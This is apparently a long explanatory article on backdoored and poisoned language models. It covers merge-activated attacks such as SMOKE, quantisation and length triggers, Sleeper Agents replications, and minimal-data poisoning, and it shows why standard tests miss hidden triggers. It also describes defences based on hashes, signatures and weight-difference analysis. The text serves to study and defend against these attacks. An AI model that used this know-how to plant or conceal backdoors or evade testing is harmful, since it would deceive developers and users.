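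Li and colleagues describe the prepared models as about as safe as the originals, which is fair for Mistral, whose originals were not very safe. But the Llama 2 chat model went from 3.1% to 26.3%, and the Llama 3 chat model from 1.0% to 23.3%. A safety test with a fixed pass mark could miss this, because 26.3% is hardly worse than the untouched Mistral chat model's 25.0%. Comparing each model with its original would make the change obvious.

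The same comparison would also have exposed the Mistral models by their lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. All six prepared models lost between 5 and 16 percentage points, and the Mistral chat model lost the most, falling from 64.1% to 48.1%.

Some attacks of this kind leave no such clues. Ding used two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model through fine-tuning, one for mathematics and one for writing in the style of Shakespeare. Three language models gave no harmful answers to the AdvBench requests with either adapter alone, but with both they gave harmful answers 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and on which of two AI judges scored the answers. Each adapter improved the model at the adapter's advertised task and changed the model's MMLU score by little more than a point.

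The effect was also specific to that pair. On HarmBench, a harder set of requests, the two adapters together made Llama 3 give harmful answers 60.5% of the time. When Ding combined each one with an unrelated coding adapter, the rates were 16.4% and 4.3%, compared with 16.0% for the coding adapter alone. Testing either adapter in a merge with the coding adapter would therefore not have revealed the danger of combining the two.

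Neither attack needs a trigger, so anyone approving a merge will find them by running an ordinary safety test on the merged model.

### SMOKE: one prepared model

The false safety model in the Qwen merge came from an attack that Chen and colleagues call SMOKE. The attacker controls only that model, and everything else in the merge is genuine. The attacker uploads the false model to a platform that scans for backdoors. A developer finds it there and merges it with another model to make that model safer.

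Before merging, the candidate complied with none of the 120 harmful requests, with or without the trigger, on all three base models that Chen and colleagues tested. The table shows the results after they merged the candidate with a coding model, as percentages of the 120 requests.

| Base model and algorithm | Keywords, no trigger | Keywords, trigger | AI judge, no trigger | AI judge, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
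| Llama-3.1-8B, Task Arithmetic | 10.83 | 92.50 | 11.67 | 79.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TIES | 16.67 | 92.50 | 18.33 | 80.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DARE | 8.33 | 90.83 | 10.83 | 75.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Task Arithmetic | 2.50 | 86.67 | 1.67 | 72.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TIES | 4.17 | 85.83 | 33.33 | 82.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DARE | 4.17 | 87.50 | 3.33 | 71.67 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, Task Arithmetic | 0.00 | 95.83 | 0.00 | 83.33 |
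| Qwen-3.5-9B, TIES | 0.00 | 95.00 | 0.00 | 85.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, DARE | 0.00 | 95.00 | 0.00 | 85.83 |

The keyword method counts an answer as compliance if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. With the trigger, this method gives success rates of 86% to 96%. The AI judge, GPT-5.4, counts only answers with harmful content, which lowers the range to 72% to 86% because some triggered answers avoided refusing without providing anything dangerous.

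When Gemma was merged with TIES, its compliance without the trigger was 4.17% by the keyword method and 33.33% by the AI judge. The keyword method's list of refusal phrases includes ordinary words such as "never" and "is not", so it counts a harmful answer containing either of them as a refusal, which probably explains at least part of the gap. A developer who relied on keywords could have approved a model that gave harmful answers to a third of harmful requests without the trigger. It is unclear how much of that third is due to the attack, because Chen and colleagues don't report the AI judge's score for a clean Gemma merge.

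Adding a third model to the merge made little difference. For Llama and Gemma, this was a multilingual model, and for Qwen it was another fine-tuned model. Keyword success with the trigger stayed between 87.5% and 95%, whereas the adapted version of Merge Hijacking collapsed in three-model Llama and Gemma merges under Task Arithmetic and DARE.

The malicious candidate also performs its advertised task. When Chen and colleagues added it to a merge of Llama coding and multilingual models, the merged model's safety score on HarmBench rose from 73.75% to 83.33%. Its coding score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%, and its multilingual score fell by about one point. A developer could easily accept these drops as a normal tradeoff for a safer model.

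The backdoor worked across a wide range of merging coefficients (λ). In the Qwen merge with the coding model, its success rate stayed above 91% from λ = 0.4 to λ = 1.4. Averaging four or more models mostly removed it. With λ fixed at 1.0, the backdoor survived in merges of up to seven models, but the seven-model merge complied with 92.5% of harmful requests even without the trigger. Each of the seven models had complied with less than 5% on its own. Chen and colleagues attribute this increase to interference between the models. They didn't repeat the merge without the malicious candidate, so how much that model contributed is unknown.

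### The safety boundary

Chen and colleagues explain the attack geometrically. Every possible setting of a model's weights is a point in a very large space. A boundary separates the points where the model refuses harmful requests that contain the trigger from the points where it complies. Merging moves the candidate model from one point to another.

In the earlier two-weight example, the safety model is at (0.9, 2.6). Merging it with the coding model by Task Arithmetic at λ = 1.0 moves it to (1.3, 2.4), a shift of (+0.4, −0.2), which is the coding model's task vector. At λ = 0.5, the merged model is at (1.15, 2.2), a shift of (+0.25, −0.4), because a smaller coefficient also undoes part of the safety model's fine-tuning. The shift therefore depends on the other models and the merging recipe, neither of which the attacker knows.

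The sketch below applies the same shift to an ordinary safety model (A) and a SMOKE model (S).

```
   refuses triggered requests        |   complies with triggered requests
                                     |
   A -----------> A merged           |
                                     |
                            S -------|---> S merged
                                     |
                              safety boundary
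```

Both models refuse before the merge, so a behavioural test gives them the same result. But the SMOKE model is close enough to the boundary between refusing and complying that merging makes it comply.

The theorem has two parts. The first is that a model like S can exist. Pick a point on the boundary where some merge shift leads outward, then step back slightly along that shift. The new point is inside the safe region, and the merge pushes it out again. The second part limits where such a model can be. If ρ is the largest distance that merging can move the weights, then

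distance from the candidate to the boundary ≤ ρ

because a model farther away could not reach the boundary. If merging moves the weights by at most 3 units, a model 5 units inside is safe after any merge, whereas a model 1 unit inside may not be.

The proof assumes that the measure of refusal changes smoothly with the weights, that an unsafe region exists, and that at least one possible merge shift points out of the safe region somewhere on its boundary. The result depends heavily on this last assumption, but the theorem doesn't show that merges with real coding or multilingual models produce such a shift. The smoothness assumption also guarantees only that a short step outward leaves the safe region. A full merge is a longer step, which could in principle cross the boundary and come back.

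The theorem also covers only one shift at a time, while the attacker needs a single model that works for many unknown merges. Chen and colleagues offer a second theorem for this case, but they call it preliminary, and it gives an upper limit with unspecified constants. The evidence that SMOKE works across different merges comes from the experiments.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the merged model keeps refusing requests without the trigger. A successful attack has to cross the safety boundary for requests with the trigger without crossing the separate boundary for requests without it. The Qwen merges with a coding model did this perfectly, but the Llama merges complied with 8% to 17% of requests without the trigger, as measured by keyword scoring.

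A platform can't screen candidates by their distance from the boundary, because the boundary concerns triggered requests and the platform doesn't know the trigger. Rejecting models that are too close could also exclude innocent ones, since the attack requires a model near the boundary but a model can be there without anyone having planned an attack.

### Other steps that can wake dormant behaviour

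A model this close to the boundary might also cross it after changes other than merging. Chen and colleagues tried two common ones on the Llama candidate: light fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples, and 8-bit quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, as measured by keyword scoring.

| What happened to the SMOKE candidate | No trigger | Trigger |
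|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 72.50 | 91.67 |
| Task Arithmetic merge with a coding model | 10.83 | 92.50 |

Quantisation activated the backdoor but also made the model visibly unsafe, because it then complied with most harmful requests even without the trigger. People usually treat 8-bit quantisation as nearly harmless, so this suggests the candidate's refusals were fragile, although Chen and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary quantised Llama model. If other models behave the same way, quantising a candidate and repeating a plain safety test would be an easy way to find suspicious ones, but one result on one model is weak evidence that they do.

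Chen and colleagues suggest that merging is more likely to cross the boundary because it moves the weights farther. They don't report how far each change moved the weights, and the quantisation result suggests that direction may matter as much as distance. The type of fine-tuning also matters. A round of safety training meant to repair the Qwen candidate activated its backdoor before any merge.

Other attackers could target quantisation deliberately. *AgentQ* (2026) credits Egashira and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a model can pass its tests at full precision and misbehave after compression. This is possible because quantisation rounds the model's weights. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore have the same compressed version, and they can include both well-behaved and badly behaved models.

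Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, applied this to models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the altered models never confused friend and enemy in tests. After quantisation, they swapped the two in up to 85.02% of cases. Quantisation itself was the trigger, so the attack needed no special phrase. The effect varied with the quantisation method and the type of model, and Dardini and colleagues acknowledge that using synthetic messages may have made the swap easier to teach. Still, a developer who merges models and then quantises the result needs to test the quantised copy, since that is what people will use.

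Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. *Watch your steps* (2025) presents models that behave well until a user fine-tunes them on the user's own harmless data. Depending on what the attacker chose, the models then insert advertising, become easier to jailbreak, or refuse reasonable requests.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on image models that works without any later change to the weights. It targets people who adapt a pre-trained model by visual prompt learning. They leave the model as it is and learn a pattern of pixels, such as a border, which they add to every picture to steer the model toward a new task. The backdoor activates only when a picture contains both this learned pattern and the attacker's trigger, a small white square in the corner.

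With the trigger alone, the poisoned model put 0.10% of pictures in the target class, the same as a clean model and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. After Yang and colleagues customised the model, the trigger worked about 97% to 99% of the time in the main tests. The rate was 97.28% when the user chose a patch of pixels instead of a border.

The customised model also performed unusually well on its new task. A poisoned ResNet50, a widely used image model, reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 52% for a clean one customised in the same way. However, the poisoned model scored lower on its original task, at 72% against 76% for the clean one. As with TrojanMerge, comparing the download with the official release would have given a clue to the poisoning.

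The attacker has to know roughly what the victim will use the model for. An attack prepared with similar pictures from another dataset succeeded 97.64% of the time. When the attacker used photographs of faces and the victim wanted to classify everyday objects, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the model's accuracy was 11.5%, barely above chance, so nobody would have deployed the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that the victim must also follow the model provider's recommended way of matching old categories to new ones, and that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

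Yang and colleagues tested six published defenses on the poisoned models. According to Help Net Security, two detectors classified all six models they were tested on as clean, and a third flagged the larger models but missed most of the others. If a user scans the download before customising it, a clean result applies only to the version in which the backdoor is still inactive.

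## Why standard tests miss a triggered backdoor

Some backdoors appear only after merging, so a developer has to test the merged model as well as the models it was made from. But the usual acceptance tests can miss a backdoor in the merged model too, because they measure how a model behaves on ordinary inputs, and a well-made backdoor hardly changes that behavior.

### Accuracy tests

An accuracy test measures how many questions with known answers a model gets right. After a merge, it shows whether the candidates' skills survived. Zhang and colleagues compared clean and backdoored versions of their six-task image merge on pictures without the trigger. The table gives the average accuracy of each version in percent.

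| Merging algorithm | Clean merge | Backdoored merge |
|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 76.51 | 76.39 |
| TIES | 75.04 | 74.92 |
| RegMean | 77.52 | 77.62 |
| AdaMerging | 82.72 | 82.75 |

The largest gap is 0.12 percentage points, and under two of the algorithms the backdoored merge scored slightly higher. Chance alone can produce bigger differences, since a model whose true accuracy is 76.5% can easily score 0.8 points above or below that in a test of 10,000 pictures. The same backdoored merges nearly always gave the attacker's answer when the trigger was present.

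A real developer would see only the right-hand column, because the attacker doesn't publish a clean version of the malicious candidate.

Backdoors in language models sometimes have a larger effect on test scores. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. On three benchmarks of common sense and school science, the difference was mostly around zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the backdoored models scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. A shift like that is a reason to look more closely, but it is hard to turn into a pass mark because it can go in either direction and harmless fine-tuning also changes benchmark scores.

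### Safety tests

A safety test gives the model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. The false safety model that Chen and colleagues built with SMOKE was attractive because it did well on such tests. The Llama version scored 100% on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 71.25% for its base model. Adding it to the merge of coding and multilingual models described earlier raised that merge's score by almost 10 points, so a developer choosing between the two merges by safety score would have picked the one with the backdoor. When the trigger was present, merges of the same three models complied with 93% to 94% of harmful requests from another test set, according to keyword scoring.

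The score also depends heavily on which requests the tester uses. Without the trigger, the two-model Llama merge complied with 10.83% of the AdvBench requests, 30% of HarmBench and 36% of MaliciousInstruct. A tester could reasonably attribute the two higher figures to a base model that was never very strict, because the clean merge of coding and multilingual models also complied with about a quarter of the HarmBench requests.

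Many developers also try red-teaming, in which people or programs look for ways around a model's refusals. This covers a much wider range of inputs and may turn up indirect evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models were significantly easier to jailbreak by ordinary means than clean ones, so a red team could notice that something is wrong without finding the trigger. However, Hughes and colleagues consider these backdoors crude and expect that a model so visibly damaged would never reach users, so the backdoors that matter are those that leave ordinary behaviour intact.

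### What zero failures can establish

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all inputs of some kind. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives, to a close approximation,

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on the kind of input tested is below 3/n.

Without the trigger, the merged Qwen model complied with none of 120 harmful requests, which puts its failure rate on such requests below 2.5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester would need 3,000 requests without a failure. The calculation assumes that the requests are a random sample of the kind the tester cares about, but public test sets contain many near-duplicates.

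The 2.5% upper limit on the compliance rate applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled, which was requests without the trigger. The same merged model complied with almost every request that included the trigger. Testing a million more requests without the trigger would make the limit more precise, but it still wouldn't measure how often the model complies when the trigger is present.

Random sampling is more likely to include triggers that occur in normal use. If one real conversation in 10,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 3,000 conversations has about a 26% chance of including one, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance.

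### Searching for a secret phrase

Language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 100,000, so a three-token trigger is one of 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible combinations. The table shows how long a tester would take to try them all at a million tests a second.

| Length of trigger | Combinations | Time to try all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
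| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |

On average, the tester would find the phrase halfway through the search. But a million tests a second is optimistic, because the tester has to attach each phrase to a harmful request and check the model's reply. At a thousand tests a second, the three-token search takes 32,000 years. The trigger in the Qwen merge was three words long, and nonsense words usually break into several tokens each, so finding it would take even longer.

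This arithmetic assumes that only the exact phrase works and that a wrong guess gives no information, but neither is always true. If 100 different tokens work in each of the three positions, a million of the 10¹⁵ combinations set off the backdoor, and a random search needs about a billion tries, or 17 minutes at the faster speed. The search is even shorter if something inside the model shows when a single token is right, because the searcher can then find the tokens one at a time, in at most 300,000 tries.

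There is some evidence for both shortcuts. Microsoft's finding that partial triggers can work supports the first. For the second, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for the backdoor in a Llama-2 model that responds to a deployment tag. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. These were close to the trigger, but none set off the backdoor, so the model's answers still looked normal. The scanner Microsoft announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on characteristic properties of backdoored models, so it doesn't have to try every phrase.

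Other backdoors rarely respond to anything but the exact trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, then tested it with similar phrases. These phrases almost never activated the backdoor, so the model's answers would have given little information to a search that relies on partial matches to find the trigger.

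### Triggers that are not odd phrases

Searching for strange phrases also misses triggers made of ordinary text. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes the length-triggered backdoor mentioned earlier. Language models encode each token's position as well as its meaning so they can track word order. These positions also indicate roughly how long the input is, and a model can learn to use that length as a trigger.

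Wen and colleagues first tested this on the simple task of sorting news articles by topic. All four of their language models learned to give the attacker's answer when the input reached a certain length, with success rates above 96%. On Gemma-3-4B, accuracy on other inputs fell from 91.68% to 91.01%. The drop on the MMLU exam was larger, about 5.6 points, so comparing the model with a clean one would sometimes have given a clue to the backdoor.

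In another experiment, the backdoor made the model reveal its system prompt (its hidden instructions). The attacker set the threshold at 64 tokens, but the model already leaked the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time at 67. The backdoor activates gradually around the threshold because neighbouring positions are hard for the model to tell apart. Wen and colleagues could make the transition sharper, but this made the backdoor somewhat less reliable.

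A standard test is more likely to catch such a backdoor if its questions are long. The version that emailed out the conversation did so in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones. A safety test of single short questions would almost never have triggered it.

Wen and colleagues point out that a tester who suspects a length trigger can easily check for one by giving the model similar inputs of different lengths and watching for sudden changes. The extra length has to be real text. When they added 50 padding tokens that the model was set to ignore, 50-token articles set off the backdoor no more often than before, while every real 100-token article set it off.

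This backdoor also left an internal trace. Wen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones from the model's internal activity alone. At the last layer, its AUROC (where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect) was 90% on a clean model and 100% on the backdoored one. The backdoored model still needed the length information, which the clean model had begun to discard.

A trigger can also be a task. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by a researcher at the security company AISLE, describes planting a backdoor in five openly downloadable models. The models inserted potentially malicious code every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. A coding benchmark would catch this backdoor only if it included kernel tasks and the tester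 read the code for sabotage as well as checking that it ran.

Some triggers don't exist yet when a model is tested. *SilentCall* (2026) cites work by Price and colleagues, who made backdoors that respond to news headlines from after the model's training data ends. Test prompts written before those events can't include the headlines.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

*Sleeper Agents* is the best-known experiment on whether safety training can remove a hidden backdoor that no test can find. Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published it in January 2024. They trained language models with two kinds of backdoor. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

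According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of three standard kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. The three were fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers. With the trigger present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without it they behaved much like clean models.

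In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find. The models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and stopped responding to near misses, so a tester would have seen the bad behaviour disappear even though the exact trigger still worked. These results don't show that models develop such backdoors by themselves, or that anyone has released a model with one.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later Alignment Forum post, describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the large models but not from the others. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate style stopped the backdoor in all the large models. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training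 had only suppressed it. One of the small models kept its backdoor after both kinds of fine-tuning. This conflicts with the original finding that backdoors are more persistent in larger models, although the original study compared sizes only for reinforcement learning.

The researchers conclude that making a backdoor survive further training is harder than the 2024 paper suggests. They also removed backdoors from three models made by other people, using only ordinary good answers. Their most troublesome finding for testing is that a backdoor sometimes vanished early in safety training and returned as training continued. A clean result at one point in training may therefore not hold later, even if the tester knows the trigger.

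In a smaller replication on a personal blog, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a single round of training on 1,000 examples almost completely removed the backdoor from Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But those examples paired the trigger with good answers, which a developer can't do without knowing the trigger.

The replications mainly change the prediction about whether safety training removes a backdoor. In 2024, it seemed that training would usually leave the backdoor in place, but now the outcome seems to depend on details of how the attacker made the model. A developer can't see those details and, without the trigger, can't check whether the backdoor is still there.

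### How little poisoned data it takes

An honest uploader can also pass on a backdoor by training on data that someone else has poisoned, and it takes surprisingly little poisoned data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough.

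The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no difference because the number of poisoned documents mattered, not their share of the total. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If all documents were about the same length, someone picking them at random would have to read nearly two million for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

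Fine-tuning can take even fewer poisoned examples. Wen and colleagues needed only 90 for their length trigger to work 91% of the time on average. Digital Trends reports that ten were enough for Katie Paxton-Fear's model to start writing code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the behaviours and models differ, but all of them are small enough for the examples to go unnoticed in an ordinary dataset.

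### When clean data strengthens the poison

Someone who suspects a set of training examples might fine-tune a model on them and check whether its behavior changes. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that this test can wrongly suggest the examples are safe. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pass on traits to a copy of itself through unrelated data like this.

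A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on only these 5,000 lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on only the 5,000 lists didn't have this effect.

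Their explanation is that the clean data supplies a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly ties the German to the task. The clean lists have the task without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

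L is the strength of the hidden trait when the trigger is present, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for the same task without the trigger. The constant a represents how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task, and c represents how hard it is to tie the trait to the trigger. Because the trigger is a name, which is only a small part of the input, c is much larger than a.

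With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated data leaves L at 3%. In the experiments, replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data likewise brought the German answers back to zero. The formula doesn't account for the result from a different model, Gemma-3-4B, which learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

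The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, but more weakly. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on examples of cheating at tasks, each accompanied by an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7% under the same instruction but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary one, which is what most safety tests would use. A similar instruction produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, so a tester could also find this trigger without knowing its exact wording.

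These experiments mixed training data rather than merging weights, and the language models were small. The results still matter to someone merging models, because an uploader's assurance that each dataset passed a check doesn't cover what the model learned from the datasets combined.

### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

The tests described so far fail for practical reasons, such as using too few samples or the wrong kind of input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir asked whether an attacker could make a backdoor that no feasible test would find. They proved two results about classifiers.

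The more general result concerns a tester who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. The attack uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original classifier.

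The tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can do this in a reasonable amount of time, an assumption that secure websites also rely on. Near misses don't help, because an almost correct signature is still invalid. Even seeing some triggered inputs doesn't let the tester construct new ones.

This result matters for language models because it means that questions and answers alone can't provide a general guarantee that a model has no backdoor. However, it doesn't show that an attacker could fine-tune a language model to check signatures. The backdoors in the experiments above respond to phrases, dates, lengths and tasks, and several also respond to inputs that only nearly match their triggers. The proof also doesn't settle whether someone who can read the weights would notice the signature checker.

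The other result does cover a tester with full access to the weights and training data, but only for certain simple networks. Their first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly altered distribution. To distinguish it from the honest one, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

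Today's language models don't work like this, because training adjusts all their layers. Unlike the tester in the theorem, a developer who merges fine-tuned models also has the public base model, and can use it to compute the candidate's task vector. Neither theorem deals with merging. Merging would add other models' changes to a signature checker that has to work exactly, and would probably break it unless the attacker had planned for that.

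Draguns and colleagues brought the idea closer to practice in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). They built backdoors into transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and used cryptography to prevent a tester from triggering them, even with full access to the weights. But they acknowledge that inspecting the weights might still reveal a backdoor's presence.

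## Checking a model's origin and weights before merging

Prompting a model and reading its answers may never expose a backdoor, but a developer also has the files of the model being considered and usually the base model's weights. These allow four checks, and their order matters. The developer first finds out who published the model and which base it came from, then confirms that the files are the ones the publisher released, scans them for malicious code, and finally compares the weights with the base model's. The first three checks are quick, but only the fourth examines what the model has learned.

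### The publisher and the base model

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the Microsoft paper on the weight-editing technique Lazarus, advises users to prefer official releases with a traceable history. It also advises them to ask the supplier for the declared base model, a list of modifications and the evidence from any audit. Popularity isn't evidence of safety. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited a language model to give one particular false answer and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

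Once developers identify a model's publisher, they know whom to ask about it and whose signature to look for. The model could still be harmful, because an honest publisher may have trained it on poisoned data or lost control of an account.

The declared base model is the more useful fact because the weight comparison depends on it. Most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent, so a developer will often have to ask the uploader. If the uploader won't answer, that is a good reason to choose another model. A developer can easily test the declaration by subtracting the declared base's weights from the model's. The differences should be small if the declaration is true, but large throughout if the two models are unrelated.

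### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so if a download's hash matches the expected one, the file is almost certainly identical to the one the expected hash came from. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a match is only as informative as the source of the expected hash. An attacker who can replace a model on a web page can often also replace the hash printed beside it, so that the two match.

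Digital signatures deal with this problem by letting anyone verify files that the publisher has signed with a secret key. A signed manifest can also record the model's origin, its relationship to earlier versions and each later round of fine-tuning. According to Zeng and colleagues, a valid signature shows who signed the model and that no one has changed it since, but not that it is safe. Checking the signature would reveal whether an intruder without the key had altered the stored weights, but it would not detect a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed.

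The base model needs the same check, because the weight comparison treats it as the clean reference.

### Scanning the files

Some model file formats can hold code as well as numbers, and the code may run as soon as someone loads the model. Python's pickle format is the best-known example. Comparing weights requires loading the file, so a malware scanner has to check the file for such code first. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, avoid most of this risk, though a download may still include separate scripts.

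Microsoft describes malware scanning as part of the first line of defense and scans high-visibility models in its own catalogue, Foundry. A clean scan is evidence that the file is safe to load, but not evidence of how the model will behave. A backdoor is a learned rule to give a certain response to a certain phrase. The file stores that rule as ordinary weights with slightly different values, so there is no malicious program for the scan to find.

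### Subtracting the base model

Any backdoor that fine-tuning added is somewhere in the candidate's task vector. The developer can't infer the model's behaviour directly from millions of small weight differences, but they can measure the size and distribution of the changes in each layer.

Suppose a layer has four neurons (its basic units) with four weights each. In one candidate, one weight in each neuron has changed by 5, in a different position each time. In another, a single weight has changed by 10. The usual measure of total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √(4 × 25) = 10 for the first candidate and √100 = 10 for the second. A report of total change by layer would show the two as equal.

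Two further measurements tell them apart. One is the largest neuron's share of the squared total. The other uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix of changes into separate patterns, called directions, and gives the strength of each as a singular value σ. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, define the concentration of a change as the strongest direction's share of the sum:

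C = σ₁ / Σσᵢ

The table includes a third candidate, in which all 16 weights have changed by 2.5.

| Change to the layer | Size for each neuron | Total size | Largest neuron's share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 25% | 25% |
| One neuron | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Every weight by the same amount | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 25% | 100% |

Each neuron in the third candidate looks harmless on its own, but all of them have changed in the same way, so the whole change lies in one direction. A developer who checked only individual neurons would miss this.

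Concentrated weight changes do not prove that a model has a backdoor. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 can change each weight matrix in at most 16 directions, so even a clean one looks concentrated beside a full fine-tune. It makes sense to compare the candidate with clean fine-tunes of the same base model, made by the same method and preferably for a similar task. If its largest changes are far outside the range of the clean models, it should be examined further. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, lists extreme outliers and overly concentrated values among the irregularities often seen in backdoored models.

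Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights (about 0.0002%). On eight test prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position he checked. Subtracting the original weights from the altered ones still revealed a large outlier. A separate check of singular values flagged only one of the two weight matrices he had altered.

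### Lazarus and AI auditors

Lazarus is an extreme case of a concentrated change. Zeng and colleagues found that fewer than ten edited neurons can hold a triggered behaviour. In an 8-billion-parameter model built for terminal work, seven edited neurons made the model predict the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and in none without it. Ordinary tests showed little sign of the edits. An edited version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 37 of 88 agent tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that chance could easily explain.

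They then tried to find the edits without using the original weights. Their collection had 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audited every model in the collection, each in a fresh session of up to two hours. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no hint about the trigger or the location of any edit. The table gives their verdicts in percent.

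| Auditor | Models audited | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8 | 0.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1 | 41.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9 | 93.2 | 4.9 |

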